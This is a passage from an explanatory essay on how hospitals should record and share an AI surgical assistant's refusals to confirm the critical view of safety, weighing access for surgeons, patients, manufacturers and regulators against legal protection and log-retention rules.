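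A hospital could discourage surgeons from turning the system off by logging when it is off and requiring a reason, since turning it off just before clipping would be hard to defend. But a surgeon might then leave it on and press it to confirm, by showing it the same dissection repeatedly or arguing with a conversational assistant. The record therefore has to include every refusal before the final answer.

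*Evolving surgical teams* also raises the concern that continuous AI recording could discourage teams from taking on high-risk patients. Operations on these patients would produce the most refusals from the AI, so a hospital that ranked surgeons by confirmation rate would penalise those who accepted difficult cases.

### Who should see the record?

Surgeons and their departments have the strongest practical claim to the record, because they can use it to improve. They will be more open about mistakes if the record cannot be used against them. Mascagni and colleagues report that hospitals capture more video, and more useful video, when they combine clear policies with incentives such as education credits and the protection of a patient safety organisation. American hospitals can send safety data to such an organisation, and federal law then generally keeps the data out of lawsuits. The protection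 does not cover the patient's medical record.

Patients should arguably see the AI's refusal because they suffer any injury and may have no other reliable account of what happened, since operative notes often overstate how well the critical view of safety (CVS) was achieved. A hospital that gave a patient a note reading "CVS achieved" without disclosing the refusal would be concealing relevant evidence. Surgeons could fairly object that "not confirmed" without explanation looks damning, even though half of such answers may be wrong.

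A reasonable compromise is for the medical record to include the AI's last answer before the cut, the number of earlier refusals, the surgeon's reason for proceeding and the system's measured error rate. The hospital could keep moment-by-moment scores and discussions of near misses in protected safety review. Patients should know about this arrangement before surgery. *Evolving surgical teams* recommends asking them separately about using AI in their operation and reusing their data, so they can accept one and decline the other.

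Manufacturers and regulators also need to see errors, including those that harmed nobody, to learn when a system has begun to fail. *Evolving surgical teams* notes criticism that existing databases of device problems capture AI failures poorly. Hospitals could share records without patients' or surgeons' names, as long as the records include the software version, because an update can change the error rate.

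How long hospitals keep the record also matters. The AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but patients need ten years of follow-up after a bile duct repair.
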